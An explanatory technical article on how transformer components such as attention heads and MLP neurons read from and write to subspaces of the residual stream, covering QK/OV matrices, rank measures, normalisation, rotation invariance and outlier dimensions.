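# How transformer components communicate through subspaces of the residual stream

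## What is the residual stream, and which parts of a transformer use it?

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a probability for every token that might come next. To do this, it keeps a vector (a list of numbers) at each position, and each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. The running total at a position is the *residual stream*. The network's *components* are the parts that add to the residual stream or compute from it: the embedding, the attention heads, the neurons of the MLP layers and the unembedding.

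In this literature, a component "reads" the stream when it multiplies the stream vector by a fixed matrix of learned weights, and "writes" to the stream when it adds a vector to it. Components in different layers are connected only through the stream. If a head in layer 9 depends on something that a head in layer 3 computed, that information must have travelled inside the sum, mixed with everything else there. This raises the question of how a later component can pick one contribution out of a sum with thousands of terms.

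### One token's path through GPT-2 small

Researchers have done much of this work on GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model has a 768-dimensional residual stream and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) of 3,072 neurons. Like most language models, it is *decoder-only*, meaning each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. As an example, this section follows the last token, "to", in the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

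The embedding matrix holds one vector of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the vector for "to" and adds a second vector that encodes the position, and this sum is the initial stream. In the first layer, each of the 12 heads computes an output of 768 numbers from the streams at this and all earlier positions, and the model adds all 12 outputs to the stream at "to". The MLP then computes an output from the updated stream at this position alone, and the model adds that too. Eleven more layers repeat the procedure. At the end, the unembedding matrix turns the final stream into one score, a *logit*, for each of about 50,000 tokens. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. "Mary" should get a higher probability than "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022)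 ran the model on 100,000 sentences of this kind and found that it gave the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time.

Since every step only adds, one can write down the stream at position $i$ on entry to layer $\ell$ in full, as Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, does:

$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c \text{ before } \ell} \Delta_c(i)$$

Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $\Delta_c(i)$ is the output of component $c$ there. The equation is exact. After the last layer of GPT-2 small, the sum has two embedding terms, 144 head outputs and 36,864 neuron outputs. The model also adds some constant vectors, which can be counted as part of the components' outputs. The unembedding is a matrix multiplication, so it distributes over the sum. Up to a final rescaling, the logit of "Mary" is therefore a sum with one term per component. *A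 Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this decomposition to measure each component's direct contribution to a prediction. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that, in a model of this design, components have no channel across layers and positions other than the residual stream.

### Why the heads simply add up

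Attention layers are usually described differently. In *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, each head produces a short result vector, and the layer joins these end to end and multiplies the long vector by one output matrix. GPT-2 small joins 12 results of 64 numbers each into a vector of 768 and multiplies it by a 768 × 768 matrix, which seems to blend the heads together.

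It does not, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, showed in one line. Cut the output matrix into 12 vertical blocks of 64 columns, one per head. By the ordinary rule for multiplying a matrix and a vector, each block meets only its own head's result:

$$\left[W_O^{1}\; W_O^{2}\; \cdots\; W_O^{12}\right]\begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \\ r^{12}\end{bmatrix} = W_O^{1} r^1 + W_O^{2} r^2 + \cdots + W_O^{12} r^{12}$$

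Suppose two heads each produce a single number, 3 and 5, and the output matrix has columns (1, 0) and (1, 2). Multiplying the matrix by the joined vector (3, 5) gives (8, 10). Computing each head's contribution separately and adding them gives the same vector, (3, 0) + (5, 10). Programmers prefer the joined form because one large multiplication runs faster on a graphics processor. The separate form is useful for analysis because it shows that each head adds to the stream independently.

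### What a head and a neuron compute

A head has four weight matrices. The query, key and value matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each turn a stream vector of 768 numbers into a vector of 64, giving a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. The head computes $A_{ij}$, the weight position $i$ gives to position $j$, by taking the dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$, dividing it by 8 (the square root of 64), and applying softmax over all allowed positions $j$. For each $i$, the weights add up to one. The head uses them to average the values, and its output matrix $W_O$ turns the 64 averaged numbers into 768.

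Substituting the definitions shows that the four matrices matter only in pairs:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^{\top}\,(W_Q^{\top} W_K)\,x_j \qquad\qquad \Delta(i) = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j$$

The product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ is the *QK matrix*, which determines where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$ is the *OV matrix*, which determines what information the head reads from those positions and how it writes that information to the destination. Both matrices are the same for every text, while the attention weights $A_{ij}$ depend on the text. People don't multiply out these products when running a model, because that would waste computation, but the products are the natural objects to study.

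An MLP neuron has a vector of input weights $r$ and a vector of output weights $w$, each with 768 entries. It takes the dot product $r \cdot x$, applies a nonlinear function $g$ to the result, and adds $g(r \cdot x)\,w$ to the stream. In GPT-2, $g$ is a smooth curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones to nearly zero.

| Object | Size in GPT-2 small | Role |
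|---|---|---|
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | 64 × 768 each | stream to query, key, value |
| $W_O$ | 768 × 64 | averaged values back to stream |
| QK matrix, $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 | where the head attends |
| OV matrix, $W_O W_V$ | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 | what the head moves |
| Neuron input weights $r$ | 768 | stream to one number |
| Neuron output weights $w$ | 768 | one number back to stream |

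Some papers write a matrix where others write its transpose. For example, Ferrando and colleagues write stream vectors as rows rather than columns, which reverses the order of every matrix product but doesn't change what the model computes.

### Some linear algebra

A *subspace* is a set of vectors that includes the origin and contains every sum and scalar multiple of its members. If the origin is in the corner of a room, the floor is a two-dimensional subspace made up of all vectors of the form (a, b, 0). *Projection* onto the floor sets the height to zero, so (3, 4, 5) becomes (3, 4, 0). Interpretability papers also use "projection" more loosely to mean multiplying a vector by any matrix, such as $W_Q$. The result often has fewer entries than the original vector.

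The *rank* of a matrix is the dimension of the subspace that its outputs fill. The matrix that sends (x, y) to (x + y, 2x + 2y) has rank one, because its outputs fill the line through (1, 2). It also loses information, because it sends (1, −1) to zero. A head's QK and OV matrices have 768 rows and columns but rank at most 64, because each first reduces its input to 64 numbers.

*Singular value decomposition* (SVD) splits any matrix into pairs of input and output directions. Each pair has a gain, called the *singular value*, and the pairs are ordered from largest gain to smallest. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. For example, the matrix that sends (x, y) to (3y, x) has two pairs. The first takes the direction (0, 1) to (1, 0) with gain 3, and the second takes (1, 0) to (0, 1) with gain 1. A matrix of rank 64 has 64 pairs with nonzero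 gain.

The *Frobenius norm* measures the overall size of a matrix. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which for the last example is √(9 + 1) = √10. For every matrix, the squared gains have the same sum as the squared entries, so the gains 3 and 1 also give √10. The rank-one matrix from the earlier example has the same norm, but its only gain is √10. The norm therefore measures the total strength of a matrix but not how many directions share it.

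### Layer normalisation, and where the plain sum stops

Before each layer reads the stream, the model applies *layer normalisation* to a copy of it, leaving the stream itself unchanged. It subtracts the average of the 768 coordinates from each of them, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, and adds another learned constant.

Most of layer normalization is compatible with the linear picture. Subtracting the average turns (1, 2, 6) into (−2, −1, 3), which is a projection that removes the direction (1, 1, 1). That projection and the learned multipliers are fixed matrices, so an analyst can merge them into the weights of whichever component reads next, and the added constants into its bias. The division by $\sigma(x)$ can't be merged this way because it depends on the text. It is a single number per position, and Wang points out that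 it rescales everything a given component reads by the same factor, so it cannot change which writer has the strongest connection to that reader. It does make strengths harder to compare along routes that pass through different layers. A very large write also raises $\sigma(x)$, which weakens what every later component reads, including components that do not read the written direction.

Whether the residual stream is a plain sum depends on where the model applies normalisation. Vaswani and colleagues originally normalised after each addition, so every layer rescaled the whole running total. Later models normalise the input to each block instead, which leaves the running total as a plain sum.

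Some of the newest large models again depart from the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters that use a constrained form of hyper-connections from *mHC* (2025). These models keep several parallel streams and remix them at every layer, with coefficients that depend partly on the input. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports an 80-billion-parameter model with Attention Residuals, which, as *Depth Memory* (2026) explains, replace the plain sum with a learned weighting of earlier layers' outputs. In both designs, a layer's input is still a weighted combination of what came before, but the weights vary with the text. In GPT-2, every weight is one. Most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes. The evidence on subspaces comes from GPT-2 and its relatives.

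### Ablation and two known circuits

To test whether a component matters, researchers *ablate* it, which means removing it or fixing its output, and see how the model's behaviour changes. The crude version sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant offset, so they replaced the output with its average over a reference set of texts. This removes whatever varies across the set, such as which name a head passes on, and keeps what is constant, such as the fact that it passes on a name. Researchers can ablate a single direction in the stream or a single weight in the same way.

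Two sets of heads serve as test cases throughout this field. An *induction head* finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token into the next position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens.

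The *indirect object identification (IOI) circuit* is a group of 26 heads in GPT-2 small that is mostly responsible for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. Some of its heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and *S-inhibition heads* move that information to the final position. There it alters the queries of *name-mover heads*, which then attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

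### The stream as a communication channel

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues drew these observations together and proposed treating the residual stream as a communication channel, because it "doesn't do any processing itself and all layers communicate through it". This view is now standard. For example, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) introduces transformer computation in the same terms.

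Part of the proposal follows from algebra alone. The stream is a sum, the heads contribute to it independently, and reading is linear apart from the division by $\sigma(x)$. Multiplying a later component's input weights by an earlier component's output weights therefore gives the earlier component's direct linear effect on the later one. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. A vector added to the stream also stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it. These properties hold even in an untrained network with random weights, so they cannot show that anything useful passes between two components.

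The rest of the proposal concerns what training produces, and the 2021 evidence for it was thin. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the embeddings and unembeddings of models with wide residual streams. Both were concentrated in a fairly small share of the dimensions, which would leave the rest free for communication between layers. The paper also argued that attention heads can easily write to separate subspaces without interacting, because each head is small. This is plausible for any two heads, but it is impossible for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small at once, because its 768 dimensions have room for only 12 fully separate subspaces of 64 dimensions each.

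The neurons make the crowding worse, because there are 48 of them for every dimension of the stream. Elhage and colleagues suspected that because of this crowding, some components do "memory management", clearing out what others wrote. They based this on neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights, and on heads that attend mostly to the current token and write back the negative of what they read there. They called these observations hints, and said that such components might delete information only under certain conditions. The models they analyzed in detail had at most two layers and no MLPs.

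## How does a head or neuron read and write only part of the stream?

Each head or neuron in GPT-2 small multiplies the 768-dimensional stream by a matrix with fewer than 768 rows, so the stream can change in many directions without affecting that component. The vector it adds to the stream also always lies in a small subspace.

### What a projection leaves out

In GPT-2 small, a head's value matrix turns 768 numbers into 64, so many different stream vectors must give the same value. Two vectors do so exactly when their difference lies in the matrix's *null space*, the set of vectors $n$ with $W_V n = 0$. The dimension of this space is 768 minus the matrix's rank. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, found that every query, key, value and output matrix in the model has rank 64, so the null space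 of each value matrix has 704 dimensions.

The 64 dimensions perpendicular to the null space are the head's *read subspace* for values. Every stream vector splits into a part in the read subspace and a part in the null space, and only the first part affects the value:

$$W_V x = W_V (x_{\text{read}} + x_{\text{null}}) = W_V x_{\text{read}}$$

An earlier component can add a very large vector inside the null space without changing the head's values, except through the rescaling by $\sigma(x)$ in layer normalisation. But few vectors lie entirely inside the null space. A random direction has on average 64/768, or one-twelfth, of its squared length in the read subspace, so by default a head reads a little of almost everything in the stream. It reads nothing from an earlier component only if the directions that component writes to are perpendicular to all 64 of the directions the head reads from.

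A head writes to the stream through its output matrix, which has 64 columns. Its output is a linear combination of these columns, so the vector it adds to the stream lies in the same 64-dimensional *write subspace* whatever the text.

A head has one write subspace but three read subspaces, because the query, key and value matrices each have their own. The query matrix reads the stream at the position where the head will write, and the other two read the positions it may attend to. The effect of an addition to the stream therefore depends on which read subspaces it lies in. If it lies in the key subspace and outside the value subspace, it changes how much attention its position gets but not what the head copies from there. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads affect the name-mover heads through the query subspace.

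Many newer models encode position with rotary position embedding, which rotates each query and key through angles that depend on the token's place in the text. Because the rotation happens after the projection, it cannot make a head read a direction that its query and key matrices leave out, as Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Attention*. The rotation does change which query directions match which key directions at a given distance.

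The other complication is *grouped-query attention*, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. This saves memory during text generation because the model stores the keys and values of all past tokens. *AttSVD* (2026) lists 40 query heads and 10 key-value heads per layer for Phi-4-14B, and 32 and 8 for Qwen3-8B. In both models, a group of four heads has four query subspaces and four write subspaces, but only one key subspace and one value subspace. The four heads can attend to different positions, but they all copy information from the same subspace of the stream.

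Sharing key-value heads can also limit how much of the stream a whole layer reads values from. According to *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-0.5B has a stream of 896 dimensions and two key-value heads of width 64. The values in each layer therefore depend on at most 128 dimensions of the stream, and no head in that layer can move information that lies in the other 768. In GPT-2 small, the 12 value subspaces of a layer could together cover the entire stream.

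### Matched directions inside a head

Knowing a head's read and write subspaces does not tell us which input leads to which output. The singular value decomposition of the OV matrix does, through its 64 pairs of directions:

$$W_O W_V = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top} \qquad\text{so}\qquad W_O W_V\, x = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x)\,u_k$$

For each pair, the head multiplies the stream's component along the read direction $v_k$ by the gain $\sigma_k$ and writes the result along $u_k$. Suppose the first two gains are 3 and 0.1, and the stream at an attended position has a component of 2 along both read directions. If the head attends only to that position, it adds $6u_1$ and $0.2u_2$. Both read directions belong to the read subspace, but the component along the second has little effect on the head's output.

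Decomposing the product of $W_V$ and $W_O$ is safer than inspecting the two matrices separately, because different pairs of matrices can have the same product. Multiplying $W_V$ by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix and $W_O$ by its inverse changes the 64 numbers inside the head, but leaves the head's output and the product's gains and matched directions the same.

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, applied this decomposition to CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common vector space. For each head in the last four layers of CLIP's image encoder, they expressed each direction in the head's 64 pairs as a combination of a few short texts. The texts for the strongest direction in one head included "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", while those for another head included "late december" and "winterwear". The method has the advantage of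 needing no images, but this also means that the result describes what a head can write. How much the head writes along a direction depends, as the paper notes, on the input's component along the paired read direction and on the attention weights.

The QK matrix also splits into pairs, each with a query direction and a key direction. Each pair adds to the attention score the product of its gain, the query token's component along the query direction, and the key token's component along the key direction. The pair contributes nothing if either component is zero. Sanyal and colleagues observe that it can also have no effect when both are large. If every token has the same component along the key direction, the pair shifts all the scores by the same amount, and softmax cancels the shift. A head can therefore have a strong read direction in its weights that doesn't affect its attention on real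 text.

### Neurons as narrow readers and writers

A plain MLP neuron is the extreme case because it reads only along its input weights $r$, which leaves a null space of 767 dimensions, and writes only along its output weights $w$. Wang calls it a rank-one reader and writer. GPT-2's activation function never falls below about −0.17, so the neuron can add a large multiple of $w$ but can subtract at most about $0.17w$.

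Many recent models, including the Llama and Gemma families, use *gated* neurons instead. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe them as having two reading vectors and one output vector:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

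Here $x$ is the normalised stream. If the gate reading is 2 and the second reading is 3, the neuron adds about 5.3 times $w_{\text{out}}$. If the second reading is −3 instead, it subtracts the same amount. If the gate reading is −5, Swish gives about −0.03 and the neuron is nearly off, whatever the second reading. The neuron reads from a two-dimensional subspace, and the effect of a write along one dimension depends on what the stream contains along the other. Gerstner and Schütze illustrate this with an imagined neuron that detects the word "review" along one direction and the expectation of a verb along the other. It therefore responds to "review" only where a verb could come next.

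A neuron strengthens what it detects when the direction it reads, $w_{\text{in}}$, nearly matches the direction it writes, $w_{\text{out}}$, and weakens it when the two are nearly opposite. Gerstner and Schütze measured the cosine between these directions in 12 models from six families. In every model, the median was positive in the early layers and negative in the last layers. This fits Elhage and colleagues' suspicion that some neurons remove what others wrote. However, the cosines are computed from weights alone, so they do not show how often those neurons remove anything on real text.

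### Why a subspace is not a reserved channel

A small example shows what these projections do and do not guarantee. Take a stream of four dimensions with two writers, A and B, and one reader that keeps the first two coordinates:

$$R = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Writer A adds (2, 1, 0, 0) and writer B adds (0, 0, 5, 0). The stream is then (2, 1, 5, 0), and the reader gets (2, 1). It receives all of A's output but none of B's, even though B's vector is longer, because B's direction lies in the reader's null space.

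If B's vector tilts by about 37 degrees but keeps its length of 5, B adds (3, 0, 4, 0). The stream becomes (5, 1, 4, 0) and the reader gets (5, 1). A supplied 2 of the 5 in the first coordinate and B supplied 3, but the reader gets only the total. It would get the same input if A had written (5, 1, 0, 0) and B had written nothing.

The size of the leak depends on the writer's strength as well as the angle. With a tilt of 6 degrees, B would leak only about 0.5, but a writer ten times as strong at the same angle would leak about 5, more than A's whole contribution. A writer with very large outputs can therefore interfere with a reader even when their directions are nearly perpendicular.

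Sometimes a reader can still separate two writers. If A wrote only along the reader's first coordinate and B leaked only into the second, the reader would receive their contributions as two separate numbers. This works only if training has arranged the directions that way, and a 64-dimensional read subspace can keep at most 64 independent directions apart. A plain neuron adds everything it receives into a single number, so it can't separate the contributions.

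Qasim and colleagues showed in real models that the origin of a stream vector makes no difference to later layers. They ran SmolLM2-135M on the question "What language is spoken in France?" and, at a chosen layer, replaced its stream with the one from "What is the capital of Australia?". The model answered "Canberra", with exactly the probabilities it gives for the Australian question. The result was the same at all 30 layers of the model and all 24 of Qwen2.5-0.5B. This follows from the architecture, because later layers have no other input and nothing in the stream marks which component or run produced a vector.

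### Designs that do reserve space

A network can prevent interference between components by giving each one its own coordinates to write to. The *disentangled transformer*, which has no MLPs, does this by appending each head's output to the stream instead of adding it. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) traces the design to 2023 work by Friedman and colleagues. A component with zero weights on another's coordinates receives nothing from it, however large its output is. Theorists like the design because, as *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) notes, it lets them trace where components read and write.

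Appending outputs makes the stream much wider. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) defines each head as appending a vector as wide as the whole stream before it, so a layer with one head doubles the width and a layer with 12 heads multiplies it by 13. Twelve such layers on top of a 768-dimensional embedding would produce about 18 quadrillion numbers per position. Reserving only 64 coordinates for each head and one for each neuron would still require 46,848 dimensions for GPT-2 small, 61 times its actual width.

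*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure* also proves that, because its width can grow, the disentangled design is equivalent to an ordinary transformer without MLPs. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) likens the design to a very wide ordinary stream in which all activations are almost perpendicular. Components that add their outputs to the same stream can therefore still use separate channels, if the stream has enough room and training makes use of it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that the previous-token heads it studied largely write to different subspaces, although nothing in the architecture enforces this separation.

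Attention Residuals keep earlier outputs partly separate by weighting them instead of simply adding them. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that the full version stores the output of every earlier attention and MLP layer as its own vector, and each later layer learns how much weight to give each one. A layer can therefore reduce the contribution of one source regardless of the direction it wrote in, which no fixed projection of a sum can do. Heads within the same layer still share a vector, so this method cannot separate them. The model must also store all those vectors, which for a 12-layer network means the embedding and 24 outputs at each position. Another version uses less memory by grouping consecutive layers into blocks and storing one summary per block, but this mixes the outputs within each block again.

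### How much of its rank a head uses

Each projection can use at most 64 dimensions. How many a head actually uses depends partly on what one counts, and papers use "rank" for several different quantities. The table shows four of them for a matrix with gains 4, 2, 1 and 1.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical rank | gains above a tiny cutoff, such as 0.1% of the largest | 4 |
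| Effective rank | exponential of the entropy of the gains' shares | 3.4 |
| 90% rank | fewest directions that hold 90% of the squared gains | 2 |
| Stable rank | sum of squared gains divided by the largest squared gain | 1.4 |

A head's individual weight matrices use most of the dimensions available to them. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that their effective rank in GPT-2 small is on average fairly close to the maximum of 64, although some heads fall noticeably below it, especially in their output matrices. The product of a head's query and key matrices seems to use far fewer dimensions. Qasim and colleagues found that the 90% rank of these QK matrices averages 21.2 out of 64 for SmolLM2-135M, 20.0 out of 64 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 70.2 out of 256 for Gemma 3-4B. In Gemma, three of the 136 QK matrices had a 90% rank of 10 or less, and one had a rank of 1. These findings are compatible because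 the 90% rank is a stricter measure, and because where the strong directions of the query and key matrices line up, their gains multiply, so the singular values of the product fall off faster than those of either matrix.

Weights show only what a head could read, but measurements of the vectors that models compute from real text are similarly mixed. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) found that, for most heads in a model's final layer, fewer than half of the available dimensions hold 90% of the variance of the value vectors. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) found low stable ranks in every layer, slightly lower for queries and keys than for values. However, *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) reports very high ranks for value vectors in middle layers. It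 used a numerical rank with a cutoff of 0.1%, which counts even directions along which the values vary very little. Most likely, heads use a few directions heavily and many others only slightly.

The outputs of whole attention layers are concentrated in the same way. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million output vectors from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the stream's width, against about 90% for MLP outputs. Keeping 39.1% of the attention output's dimensions, or about 1,600 of 4,096, recovered more than 99% of the performance that the model loses without that output. Recovering as much for MLP outputs required keeping 95.3% of the dimensions.

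Removing the directions with small gains can test whether they matter. Qasim and colleagues cut the key and value projections of two small models from 64 dimensions to 32. The 32 strongest directions held over 95% of the squared gains, but at most 15% of the tokens the models then generated matched the originals. Matching tokens is a strict test, since one early difference changes all the text that follows, but the models' probabilities had also shifted drastically. Because the cut was in the key and value projections, it doesn't directly test the QK matrices with the low 90% ranks, but it does show that a small gain doesn't prove a direction is unused.

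Sanyal and colleagues scored each pair of directions in a QK matrix by its gain times a measure of how much real tokens vary along the two directions, then removed the lowest-scoring pairs. They tested this in RoBERTa-base, which has 12 layers and heads of width 64, on a reading-comprehension benchmark where the intact model scores 83.01. Cutting the heads in the last four layers to an average of 29 pairs each lowered the score only to 82.85, while applying the same rule to the middle four layers lowered it to about 52.

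They also compared their rule, which takes real inputs into account, with one that ranks pairs by gain alone. They used each rule to prune pairs in the middle four layers, then tested the results on a second benchmark, where the intact model scores 70.81. Ranking by gain kept about ten more pairs per head but scored 20.73, while their rule scored 59.77. Evidently, a head's inputs rarely vary along many of the directions it amplifies most, and some weaker directions carry information the model needs.

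Even the better score does not predict how much a cut will reduce accuracy. In a 12-layer image classifier, Sanyal and colleagues discarded the same share of the total score from different groups of layers. Cutting directions from the last three layers removed the least computation, and so the fewest directions, but lowered accuracy the most, from 81.08% to 71.63%. Cutting directions from three middle layers lowered it only to 77.94%.

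## Do the individual coordinates of the stream mean anything?

The read and write subspaces of GPT-2 small are sets of directions in a 768-dimensional space, and most of these directions combine many coordinates. A coordinate is one of the stream's 768 numbers at each position. A basis is *privileged* if its axes differ in kind from randomly chosen directions. The MLP neurons form a privileged basis because the model applies the nonlinear function $g$ to each neuron's number separately, and mixing two neurons' numbers beforehand would change the result. No component applies such a function to the stream's coordinates, so the stream's axes could be arbitrary, and many researchers have assumed they are. In trained models, however, the axes are slightly privileged, and a few coordinates stand out strongly.

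### Rotating the whole model

An *orthogonal* matrix $Q$ satisfies $Q^{\top}Q = I$. It rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Take any transformer, ignore normalisation for the moment, and change its weights as follows:

$$\mathrm{emb}' = Q\,\mathrm{emb} \qquad R' = R\,Q^{\top} \qquad W' = Q\,W \qquad U' = U\,Q^{\top}$$

Here $R$ is any matrix that reads the stream, such as a head's $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$, or a neuron's input weights. $W$ is any matrix that writes to it, and $U$ is the unembedding. Position vectors and the constant vectors that layers add change in the same way as the embedding.

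The new model starts with the stream $Qx$ where the old one had $x$. Suppose this relation holds on entry to some layer. Each component then reads $R\,Q^{\top}Q\,x = Rx$, as before, so all queries, keys, values, attention weights and neuron activations are the same. Where the old component added $\Delta$, the new one adds $Q\Delta$, and the stream becomes $Qx + Q\Delta = Q(x + \Delta)$. The relation therefore holds after that layer and, by induction, after every layer. The unembedding then gives $U\,Q^{\top}Q\,x = Ux$, so the logits are identical for every text.

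For example, in two dimensions, a neuron with input weights (1, 2) gets 3 + 8 = 11 from the stream vector (3, 4). Rotating both vectors by a quarter turn, which sends (a, b) to (−b, a), changes the stream vector to (−4, 3) and the weights to (−2, 1). The neuron still gets 8 + 3 = 11. The rotation changes the stream's first coordinate from 3 to −4 but doesn't change the neuron's activation.

### What normalisation allows

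The proof uses only the fact that the readers undo the $Q$ that the writers apply. Without normalisation, any invertible matrix $S$ would also work, with $S$ applied to the writers and $S^{-1}$ to the readers. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) first state the argument in this general form in the Anthropic report *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*.

Many recent models use *root-mean-square normalisation* (RMSNorm). It divides the stream by the square root of the average squared coordinate, which is proportional to the vector's length, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Rotations pass through the division because they preserve length. Stretches do not. Doubling the first coordinate of (3, 4) gives (6, 4), which is 1.44 times as long, while the same stretch makes (4, 3) 1.71 times as long. The division would shrink the two tokens' streams by different factors,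 and no fixed change to the readers could make up for both. For this reason *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) allows any invertible matrix in models without normalisation but only orthogonal ones in models with RMSNorm. (A uniform rescaling of the whole stream is also harmless, since the division cancels it.)

Each learned gain in the normalization still scales a single coordinate, so *QuaRot* (2024) merges the gains into the weights of the components that read from the stream before rotating the model. This leaves only the division in the normalization step.

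Layer normalisation, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so the stream can't be rotated freely. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) solve this by moving the subtraction into the components that write to the stream. Subtracting the average is linear, so doing it to every output before the addition gives the same result as doing it to the sum. The average of the stream is then always zero, which reduces layer normalisation to RMSNorm, and GPT-2 can be rotated freely too. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) adds that $Q$ can have more rows than columns, which moves the stream into a wider space without changing the outputs, so a model's function does not determine the number of coordinates.

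Engineers use this freedom to compress models. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the axes to align with the directions in which the stream varies most, then delete the rows and columns of the weight matrices for the remaining directions. They removed up to 25% of the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model while keeping 99% of its performance on standard tasks. *QuaRot* uses rotations to spread very large coordinates across all the others, so that a model can run on four-bit numbers. Elhage and colleagues tested the invariance directly by applying random rotations to a trained model. The loss rose on average, but by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

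### The function and the training process

According to the rotation argument, every trained model belongs to a large family of models with different coordinates but the same outputs. The argument doesn't determine which of these models training produces. If neither the initial weights nor the training procedure depended on the choice of axes, every rotation would be equally likely, and a coordinate would be no more meaningful than a random direction. A training procedure that does depend on the axes can produce a model with special coordinates, even though a rotated version without them would work equally well.

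*Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) does not depend on the choice of axes. At each step, it subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights, and rotating the weights rotates the gradient in the same way. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) concludes that if two transformers differ only by a rotation of the stream, and SGD trains both on the same data in the same order, their outputs agree at every step.

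But Adam, the optimiser used to train most large language models, takes steps that depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. It keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides that weight's step by the square root of this average. On the first step, this division leaves only the sign of each gradient entry. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), Adam's step is proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes about (1.41, 2.83). Adam's step is again proportional to (1, 1) in the new axes, but in the original axes that step points along (1.41, 0), a different direction from before.

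*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that Adam is unaffected by reordering coordinates or flipping their signs, but not by rotations in general. In one experiment, Singh trained pairs of transformers that started out identical except for a rotation of the 64 numbers inside each head, which leaves the QK matrix unchanged. Under Adam, the two models began to differ at the first step, and by the end of training their QK matrices differed by 56% in relative Frobenius distance. This rotation acts inside the heads rather than on the stream, but Adam depends on the coordinates for the same reason in both cases.

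### Outlier dimensions

Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues found such *outlier dimensions* in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had between 20 and 60 of them in a stream of 1,280 dimensions. We wouldn't expect this if features pointed in random directions, because each feature would then spread over all the coordinates. In a stream of 768 dimensions, for example, a feature of length 100 would add only about 3.6 to a typical coordinate.

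Much larger models also have outlier dimensions. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that two coordinates in Qwen3-235B-A22B have values above 1,000 at the first token of a text. One of them, coordinate 1423, is also unusually large at most other tokens, whatever the text. GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3 also have fixed outlier dimensions.

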